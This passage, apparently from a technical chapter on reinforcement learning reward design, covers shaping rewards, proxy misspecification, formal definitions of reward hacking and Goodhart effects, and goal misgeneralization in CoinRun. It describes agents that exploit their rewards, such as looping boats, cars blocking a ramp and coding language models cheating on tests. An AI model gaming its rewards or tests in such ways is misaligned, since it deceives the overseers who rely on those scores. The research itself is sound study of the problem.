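Under the fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same step in front of two histories can weaken the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step, but cannot reverse it. The road task breaks this condition because keeping left at first makes keeping left better later on, and keeping right at first makes it worse.

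Safety limits can break the independence condition. Suppose an operator wants the fastest service with at most two crashes per million days. A slow policy causes one and a fast policy causes three, so the operator picks the slow one. Now suppose that, under either policy, a daily coin toss decides whether the car stays parked. The rates fall to 0.5 and 1.5, both within the limit, so the operator picks the fast one. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same reversal. A designer can still impose such a limit, but only as a separate constraint on training, not as another term in the sum.

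It is debatable whether the conditions are requirements of good sense or restrictions on what people may want. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale, such as the goal of someone who refuses to trade lives against minutes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that a value has no meaning apart from the preferences it represents. We can call a collision penalty of 10 harsh or lenient only after working out which gambles it makes worth taking, as Knox and colleagues did.

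### Reward weights since 2025

Recent driving research has tried both to get rid of the weights and to train one policy for many sets of weights at once.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the usual weighted sum with the percentage of the route that the car completes. At each step the reward is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage completed in that step. Each $p_t$ is a factor that drops below one while the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the run and subtracts $T = 1$.

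They compared it with the reward function of Roach, an earlier system. Roach's function rewards the car for matching an ideal speed, position and direction. The ideal speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car receives the full speed reward. Some of the trained cars learned to stay stopped through the short green phase and wait for the next red light.

The comparison also depended on batch size, the number of samples in each learning update. With batches of 256, agents trained on the Roach reward scored 34 out of 100, and agents trained on the new reward scored 21. With batches of 1,024, the scores were 2 and 38. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger batches make training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when the reward has many competing terms. With 300 million samples of driving and still larger batches, agents trained on the new reward scored 64.

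Yet it fails the test of the parked car, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1, or 49, while one that stays parked earns 0. The penalty is deliberately small so that the agent isn't punished for starting to drive. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward so that the best possible policy completes the route without breaking any rules. That does little to ensure that the reward ranks imperfect policies correctly, and every real policy is imperfect. The benchmark has the same flaw, since its score multiplies route completion by a penalty for each violation, so a car that never moves scores zero.

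*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) also uses a weighted sum as its reward, but gives each simulated road user its own random weights, which the policy receives as an input. A single network learned to drive cautiously under some weights, to run red lights under others and, in rare cases, to drive against the traffic. It trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data, and averaged over 3 million km between incidents in simulation.

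This postpones the choice of weights, because somebody still has to pick a set before the car drives. No set is neutral, even for a benchmark. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that the penalty for running a red light in CARLA is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle, whereas the nuPlan benchmark does not count red-light violations and rewards progress.

Several research teams adopted the method in 2026. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains with random weights, then fixes them at one "careful-driver" setting. *CounterPlay* (2026) trains such a policy further, mainly for the one setting it will use. *Pictura* (2026) adds a speeding penalty to Apple's design, for a total of eleven terms. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, rebuilt the Apple reward with a lane-centring weight that varies by a factor of 100 between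 agents. They were unsure whether they had matched the original because the Apple paper gives contradictory descriptions of the reward at stop lines, the kind of gap that Knox's eighth check is meant to catch.

Other researchers doubt that better weights will be enough. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies that maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers, and it adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), adding half an hour of human driving data cut the at-fault collision rate of policies trained on 100 maps from 28.9% to 16.8%, in traffic made up of simple rule-following cars. Training on 10,000 maps with no human data brought the rate down to 3.2%. Nobody could have predicted the effect of the extra maps from the reward function, which doesn't specify how many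 maps are used in training.

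## A bicycle that circled and a boat that never finished

The researchers who rewarded cars for staying in lane were using an old technique, and one of its best-known failures involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an agent the task of keeping a simulated bicycle upright and steering it to a goal, which was 1,000 metres from the start according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024). A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach the goal by chance, so in their first experiments Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it but did not punish it for driving away.

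The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote the researchers' explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". Some later retellings put the circles around the goal, which suggests that the bicycle had nearly reached it.

A rough calculation shows how circling can earn more than riding to the goal. Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of radius $r$, far from the goal, each lap brings the agent about $2r$ closer and then back again. The lap is $2\pi r$ metres long, so circling earns about 0.32 points per metre ridden, whatever the radius. Riding straight to the goal earns one point per metre, but only for the 1,000 metres it takes to get there.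 If later points count as much as early ones, circling earns more in total after about 3,140 metres, which is 25 laps at a radius of 20 metres or 10 laps at 50.

The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

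The term "shaping reward" suits the bicycle better than the boat, although *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the boat's points. Randløv and Alstrøm had a goal and added a reward to guide the agent towards it, whereas OpenAI used an existing score designed for human players. People who play a racing game usually want to finish the race anyway, so the score did not have to reward finishing.

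Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe several failures of this kind in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and lifting it. One version they tried led to a grip that was no use for stacking. In another case, the arm would not stack the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. An arm also learned to flip the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it.

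### A small payment that never stops

Klassen gives a version of the bicycle problem small enough to solve by hand. Four positions, A, B, C and D, lie in a row, with the goal just beyond D. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and earns 100 for the move from D into the goal, which ends the run. To help the agent learn, the designer adds 3 points for each move along the row towards the goal, so the agent now earns 2 for a move forward and still loses 1 for a move back.

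An agent that has reached D can finish and receive a reward of 100. It can also go back to C and return, which gives a reward of −1 and then +2, a net gain of 1 per round trip. Without discounting, a hundred round trips give as much reward as the goal, and because the agent can make as many as it likes, it gets the most reward by never finishing.

Klassen's example has no discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$, going back and forth for ever is worth

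$$-1 + 2\gamma - \gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 - \dots = \frac{2\gamma - 1}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

Setting this equal to 100 gives $100\gamma^2 + 2\gamma - 101 = 0$, so the agent's preference flips at $\gamma \approx 0.995$. The endless shuttle is worth about 49 points at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent finishes, but about 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so it never does. Both are common discount factors, and someone who read only the reward function could not tell which behaviour to expect.

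The size of the hint also matters. If the designer had added 2 points or fewer for each move forward, a round trip would not have produced a net gain in points at any discount factor, and the hint would have been harmless.

Tracing a loop on paper like this is an easy way to check a shaping reward, and it would have revealed the bicycle's circles before any training. The boat's loop would have been much harder to predict. Although the scoring rule was simple, a designer would also have had to know that one lagoon held three targets close enough together for a boat to hit each one as it reappeared.

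### Charging for the way back

The obvious repair is to take back the reward for a forward move when the agent undoes it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising that state is. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

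$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that adding this shaping reward does not change which policies are best.

The name comes from physics, and height on a hill is a good comparison. A walker who returns to their starting point is back at the same height, whichever path they took.

The proof takes a few lines. Let a run pass through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

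$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big]$$

Each term with a plus sign cancels the term with a minus sign in the next bracket. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and all that remains is

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run ends in a goal state, the designer sets the potential there to zero and the first term disappears. If the run goes on for ever, the first term shrinks to nothing, provided that $\gamma$ is below one and the potentials stay within some limit. Either way, the return with shaping is

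$$G' = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $G$ is the return without it. The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and their order stays the same. Chance events don't matter, because the equation holds for every single run and therefore for the average. Policies that fall short of the best also keep their distance from it. One that was 5 points worse is still 5 points worse.

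For the row of positions, let $\Phi$ be −9 at A, −6 at B, −3 at C and 0 at D and at the goal. The move from C to D brings a shaping reward of 3, as before. The move from D back to C now brings $-3\gamma$. A round trip from D is therefore worth

$$(-1 - 3\gamma) + \gamma(-1 + 3) = -1 - \gamma$$

This is what the agent would receive for two moves without shaping rewards, so it no longer gains by going back and forth. Doing so for ever is worth −1,000 at a discount factor of 0.999, while finishing is worth 100. An agent that starts at A still receives shaping rewards on the way to the goal, and they add up to 9 whichever route it takes.

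The $\gamma$ in the formula is easy to leave out. If the designer adds the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, an agent that goes from C to D and back gains 3 now and loses 3 one step later, when a point counts for slightly less. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round trip gives a net gain of 0.03. The penalty for moving is far larger in this example, but in a task without one, the agent could keep collecting reward by going back and forth.

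Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. They used the theorem to explain several well-known bugs, including one in a soccer robot built by David Andre and Astro Teller. The robot was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it.

The converse is about which changes are safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In a particular environment, more changes are harmless, like the hint of 2 points in the row. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. The basic idea is older than 1999. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with a similar result in 1975 and traces shaping to Skinner's experiments with animals in the 1930s.

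### What the designer still has to get right

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. If the designer of the row gave A the highest potential and D the lowest, each move towards the goal would bring a penalty. Finishing would still be the best policy, but the penalties would discourage an agent that had never reached the goal from leaving A.

The ideal potential is the state's true value, the return that the best policy would get from there. With that potential, the expected reward is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every worse one. The agent could then act perfectly by looking one step ahead. But anyone who knows these values has already solved the problem, so designers have to estimate them.

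Ng and colleagues tried this in a grid world where each step cost 1 point and each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated the value of a cell as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, which gives −22.5 for a corner 18 moves away. Agents that used this estimate as their potential learned faster than agents without one, and even half the estimate sped up learning. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag it collected.

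Even with a sensible potential, the guarantee covers the best policy, not the one that limited training produces. Some algorithms keep a running estimate of the return for each action in each state. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that if one such learner gets potential-based rewards and another gets none but starts with estimates raised by the potential, both make the same updates throughout learning. In the hungry-thirsty grid, the table's initial values probably decided whether an agent explored enough to learn to eat. A potential can similarly help or hinder exploration, though the effect wears off with enough experience.

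The best reward in that grid penalized thirst at every step, so it was not potential-based. A designer who allowed only potential-based hints would have ruled it out.

The Lego arm that kept holding its brick may also have failed because of limited training. In the final version of the reward, an arm that held the brick could receive at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a run of 150 steps. Arms that reliably stacked the bricks scored more than 100. If the values were similar when the problem appeared, stacking was already the better policy, but the agent could discover this only by giving up the steady reward for holding the brick.

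Time limits can also weaken the guarantee. If the designer stops a run after $T$ steps and ignores what would have followed, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term is still 22% of the final potential after 150 steps. An agent can then gain by ending in a high-potential state, even if it never finishes the task.

The boat's problem is more basic because shaping theory assumes that the underlying reward is right, and in CoastRunners that reward was only the game's points. Suppose a typical human run scores 100 and the circling boat scores 120. A potential-based shaping reward for progress toward the finish line would shift both returns by the same amount. Circling would still win by 20, so OpenAI would have had to change what earned points in the game.

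OpenAI's suggested remedies all use information from outside the score. An agent could imitate human players, people could rate its runs, or it could play many similar games and work out the usual aim of a race. Clark and Amodei warned that the agent might draw the wrong lesson from those other games. If every game it had seen gave only a small penalty for leaving the road, it might treat leaving the road as minor even where the stakes were higher. They also complained that behaviour like the boat's violates the basic engineering principle that "systems should be reliable and predictable".

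### Progress rewards in recent work

None of the driving papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in depth discussed this guarantee, but some newer rewards avoid loops anyway. Jaeger and colleagues' 2025 reward gives a car credit for the percentage of the route it completes, and the total can't exceed 100, so the car gains nothing by circling. But progress is the main objective there, not a hint added to another reward, so the theorem doesn't help if progress is the wrong thing to reward.

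Other recent rewards do not have the potential-based form. The lane-centring term in the self-play reward that Sisask and colleagues rebuilt in 2026 depends on where the car is at each step, not on whether its position has improved, so a car can collect or lose the same amount indefinitely. The other terms and their weights determine whether this distorts the driving, so the designer has to train the policy to find out.

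*Exploring the RL problem*, a tutorial for Nvidia's robot-training software Isaac Lab, shows how a reward can produce unexpected behavior even when a robot can't accumulate it by going in circles. The tutorial trains small wheeled robots to drive in a commanded direction. The reward is a robot's forward speed multiplied by a number that is positive when the robot faces the commanded direction and negative when it faces the other way. If the robot doesn't slide sideways, this product is its speed in the commanded direction. Driving in a circle therefore earns no net reward, because the robot loses as much on the way back as it gains on the way out.

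The robots learned quickly, but when the command pointed behind them, they drove there in reverse. Both factors were then negative, so their product was positive. According to the tutorial, this may be what the designer wants. A robot with a front camera would probably need a different reward. Adding a potential-based hint would not be enough, because reversing is one of the best policies under the reward as written.

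Another approach is to help the learner without changing the reward. Popov and colleagues started some runs partway through the task, in states that a previously trained controller had reached. The arm had earlier learned nothing from the plain reward for stacked bricks, but with these starting states every agent learned to stack from it within a million steps, equivalent to less than an hour on 16 robots. The agents could not exploit a grasping reward because there no longer was one. However, the method required a controller or human demonstrator that could already do the task.

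Bicycle research has moved in a similar direction. According to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model*, later learning algorithms worked without the shaping that Randløv and Alstrøm used. The paper's own agent learned through a curriculum of increasingly difficult training tasks and can follow slaloms, lane changes and full circles at 2 to 7 metres per second.

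## A traffic controller that stopped cars from merging

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle and OpenAI's boat were single accidents, so they don't show whether a more capable agent would have done better or worse with the same reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine deliberately wrong proxy rewards, trained agents of different abilities on each, and scored the agents by the task metric, which researchers in this area call the true reward. Scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

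The agents worked in four simulations. In the traffic simulation, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among many that drive like humans, either where a ramp joins a highway or where a road narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID simulation, modelled on Austin, Texas, it tightens, relaxes or keeps social distancing rules each day, on a five-stage scale. In the glucose simulation, it sets the insulin dose for a patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes. The last is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

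The proxies contain three kinds of error. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because accelerating burns fuel. A reward that penalises acceleration too lightly has the wrong weights. A reward that measures average speed instead of commute time uses the wrong concept, and one that measures speed on the highway but not on local streets has the wrong scope.

| Simulation | Error in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward as networks grew |
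|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No fall |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Sudden fall |
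| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Concept | No fall |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Fall, but not a sudden one |

### The car on the ramp

In the merging case, the designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed. Higher average speed usually means shorter commutes, but a car that joins a busy highway makes the cars behind it brake, which lowers the average speed.

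The proxy, average speed, can be higher when a car never merges. In an invented example, ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If it stops on the ramp, the other ten keep going at 25, and the average across all eleven is 250/11, or about 22.7.

Commute time gives the opposite ranking. If the ramp car merges, all eleven cars take 50 seconds to travel one kilometre. If it stays stopped, the other ten take 40 seconds each, but the ramp car still hasn't arrived after ten minutes. By then the average is 91 seconds, and it keeps rising.

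With $n$ cars on the highway, stopping one car on the ramp increases the reward if it raises the others' speed by more than a fraction $1/n$, which is 10% for ten cars and 1% for a hundred.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Large networks learned to block the ramp by stopping the cars they controlled. The sum above is enough to predict the blocked ramp, but not that it would depend on the size of the network. Pan and colleagues later used a network with one hidden layer of four units as their model of acceptable driving. A designer who tested the reward on a network like that would have seen the reward work.

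### Five proxies that failed and four that did not

Pan and colleagues varied the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. As the networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose, but the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a threshold where the agent's behaviour also changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these thresholds phase transitions.

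Two of the five failures are debatable. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions before many people were in intensive care, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political cost of imposing rules before the public can see a reason for them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weight on that cost as 10, the same as the weight on infections.

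In the glucose simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units, but the larger networks' treatment still cost more overall. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but swapped the roles, making health the true reward and cost the proxy. Which policy counts as hacking therefore depends on which measure the researcher chose as the true reward.

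The four harmless proxies matter as much as the failures because they were also wrong. Three had incorrect weights, and only one of the study's four weighting errors did any damage. The fourth harmless proxy rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, although the true reward was the game's score. This "pacifist" reward still produced good scores because larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying.

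Network size is only one measure of an agent's ability, and whether a proxy reward does harm can depend on the measure. The Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement was harmless as networks grew, but when the researchers trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also varied the precision of the traffic policy's control by rounding its acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the COVID simulation, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy.

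More recent evidence on capability is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests, though no model's gap was zero.

A positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward does not rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs, for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the policy with the highest proxy reward. It was positive in most cases, including cases of reward hacking, and training lowered it without making it small. Only the average-speed proxy in the merging case had a negative correlation. Checking the correlation can still help a designer spot a bad proxy, because that proxy led to the most hacking and the proxies with very high correlations led to none.

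### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Nine hand-made proxies are too few to tell us how often a flawed reward is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the question mathematically. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

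$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The two rewards rank the pair in opposite orders, and ties don't count. Knox and colleagues looked for this kind of reversal when they compared a crash with a parked car.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Here are three of its possible policies, with two proxies that leave something out:

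| Policy | True reward | Proxy for the attic only | Proxy for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the attic above the other two rooms together. The attic-and-bedroom proxy gives those two policies equal reward but doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable on these three policies.

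A policy that always cleans the attic and cleans each of the other rooms with a probability of 10% has a true reward of 1.2 and a reward of 1.1 under the attic-and-bedroom proxy. The proxy therefore ranks it above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 2. If the first policy cleaned only the attic, the two would tie under the proxy, which would be harmless, but a little randomness is enough to reverse their true order.

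The theorem generalises this. Suppose a set of policies contains some policy along with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because each of those sets still contains some policy along with all its slight variations.

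This is because a policy's return is a sum over every state and action of the reward multiplied by the visit count, which is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Two reward functions are therefore two directions in the space of visit counts. If the counts can change in every direction and the two rewards don't point the same way, some small change will raise one return and lower the other.

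A finite list of policies leaves gaps between its members, and Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always has an unhackable proxy with a different ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, two rewards can only agree, disagree completely or be constant. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment. It proves that such a model also reverses the order of some policies when the set of policies is large enough, and that a finite list does not guarantee a safe alternative.

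Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A robot that learns to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low. Similarly, the four harmless proxies probably rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, but training did not lead the larger networks to a bad one.

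### Why optimising a proxy helps at first

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it implies that training on a proxy will raise the true reward up to some point and then lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this with the geometry of visit counts. The visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a face, and then it has to move along that face.

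The effect appears even in a rectangular room that measures 3 metres from west to east and 1 metre from south to north. The true reward is 2 for each metre north minus 1 for each metre east, and the proxy reward is 1 for each metre north or east. Training starts in the south-west corner.

The proxy rises fastest towards the north-east, so training moves that way until it reaches the north wall, 1 metre north and 1 metre east of the start. There the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 1. Moving east along the wall still raises the proxy, so training continues to the corner, where the proxy is 4 and the true reward is 2 − 3 = −1.

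If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, optimising the proxy from a point inside the solid always raises the true reward until the policy reaches a wall. Each wall changes the direction of travel, and the true reward may then start to fall. The best policy for a reward sits at a corner, and a small change in the reward's direction can make a different corner the best one, so behaviour can change abruptly. This is only an analogy for the thresholds Pan and colleagues found, because they kept the proxy fixed and changed the network.

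The proxy also rises more slowly after each wall, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a signal to stop. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \lVert R \rVert \sin\theta$$

$J$ is the return under the proxy and $\eta_i$ stands for the visit counts of $\pi_i$, so the left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance. $\lVert R \rVert$ is the largest such gain possible in any direction.

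In the room, the gain is 1.41 per metre before the wall and 1 per metre along it. The true angle is about 72 degrees, which gives a threshold of 1.34. A designer who knows this angle therefore stops at the wall, where the true reward is highest. A designer who is sure that the angle is at most 40 degrees gets a threshold of 0.91 and continues to the corner, where the true reward is −1.

Being cautious can also lose true reward. If the true reward were 1 for each metre north and 2 for each metre east, it would be only 18 degrees from the proxy. The designer who allowed for 72 degrees would still stop at the wall with a true reward of 3, when the corner would give 7. The rule often stops too early for the actual reward because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle.

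Karwowski and colleagues tested this on grid worlds and other small artificial environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That figure doesn't estimate the rate in real projects, because the proxies were blends of the true reward with a random one, not rewards written by a person. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. In large environments, estimating the visit counts also takes a lot of computation.

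### Staying close to a policy that already works

Almost every proxy is hackable by the strict definition, so Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser one that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy had. In the merging case, average speed counts as a proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when everyone drives like a human. The correlation breaks down when a car waits on the ramp forever, which human drivers almost never do.

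Their remedy is to penalise the policy for straying from what the base policy does. Training maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi, \pi_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

where $J$ is again the return under the proxy, $r$ is its correlation with the true reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spend their time. If the base policy spends 1% of its time stopped on the ramp and the new one spends 2%, $\chi^2$ is about 0.01. If the new policy spends half its time there, it is about 24.

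| Training | True reward, traffic (thousands) | True reward, pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in both simulations. Policies trained with it achieved 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. A good pandemic policy may differ so much from the base policy that the penalty discourages it.

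These results also use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked using the true reward. At a quarter of that strength, the traffic score was −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. Liu and colleagues object that a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They train the policy against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy, and choose that correlation by the policy's worst-case score. They chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.7 for the pandemic, but acknowledge there is no principled way to find the right value.

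Another option is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired reward does at least as well as the base policy, so the repaired reward is not hackable under the looser definition.

### Forecasting the sudden change

Pan and colleagues concluded that extending a visible trend is not enough to catch reward hacking, since the trend may look fine until the threshold. They instead tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Their score was the chance that a detector rates a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. On policies trained with the average-speed proxy in the merging case, three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The third scored 88% on the COVID proxy that omits political cost but only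 57% on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope, so a designer would need to know which failure to expect before choosing a detector.

Forecasting has since improved for language models that learn to write code and can cheat on the tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which the model cheats in at least half of its sampled answers. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that the model will solve it, cheat on it or do neither. It repeatedly draws outcomes from these probabilities and updates the probabilities using rules learned from earlier training runs.

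The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight new training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Training the larger model five times under each set-up gave a worse estimate, off by 23.5%, because runs of the same set-up vary so much.

The onset of hacking depended on both how often the model cheated before training and how the training was set up. Hacking took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem or started with the easy ones. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that it also comes sooner when fewer correct solutions count towards training. Deng and colleagues used their forecasts to choose new problem orders, which delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders.

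Warning signs may appear earlier inside the model. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that models internalise the proxy reward before they openly hack it, and that measuring this internalisation helps forecast when the hacking will begin and how severe it will be.

SimHack predicts when a known form of cheating will take over. It covers two loopholes that the researchers could already detect, and it needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems. The blocked ramp would be harder to predict, because the small networks let cars merge, so runs with them would have contained little or no hacking to learn from.

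## A game agent with a correct reward and the wrong goal

Pan and colleagues made their nine rewards wrong on purpose, but an agent trained on the simple platform game CoinRun learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. It receives 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Reaching the coin is the goal of the game, so the reward has no loophole and no shaping term.

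Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Each level had a coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

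The agent still got past the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a capability failure, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. It also differs from reward hacking, because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly even on the written reward.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the way. The researchers think the agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

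### Two goals with the same score

Suppose one policy heads for the coin and another heads for the right-hand end, and both survive every level. Their rewards are:

| Level | Policy that heads for the coin | Policy that heads for the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Test level, coin on the way | 10 | 10 |
| Test level, coin off the route | 10 | 0 |

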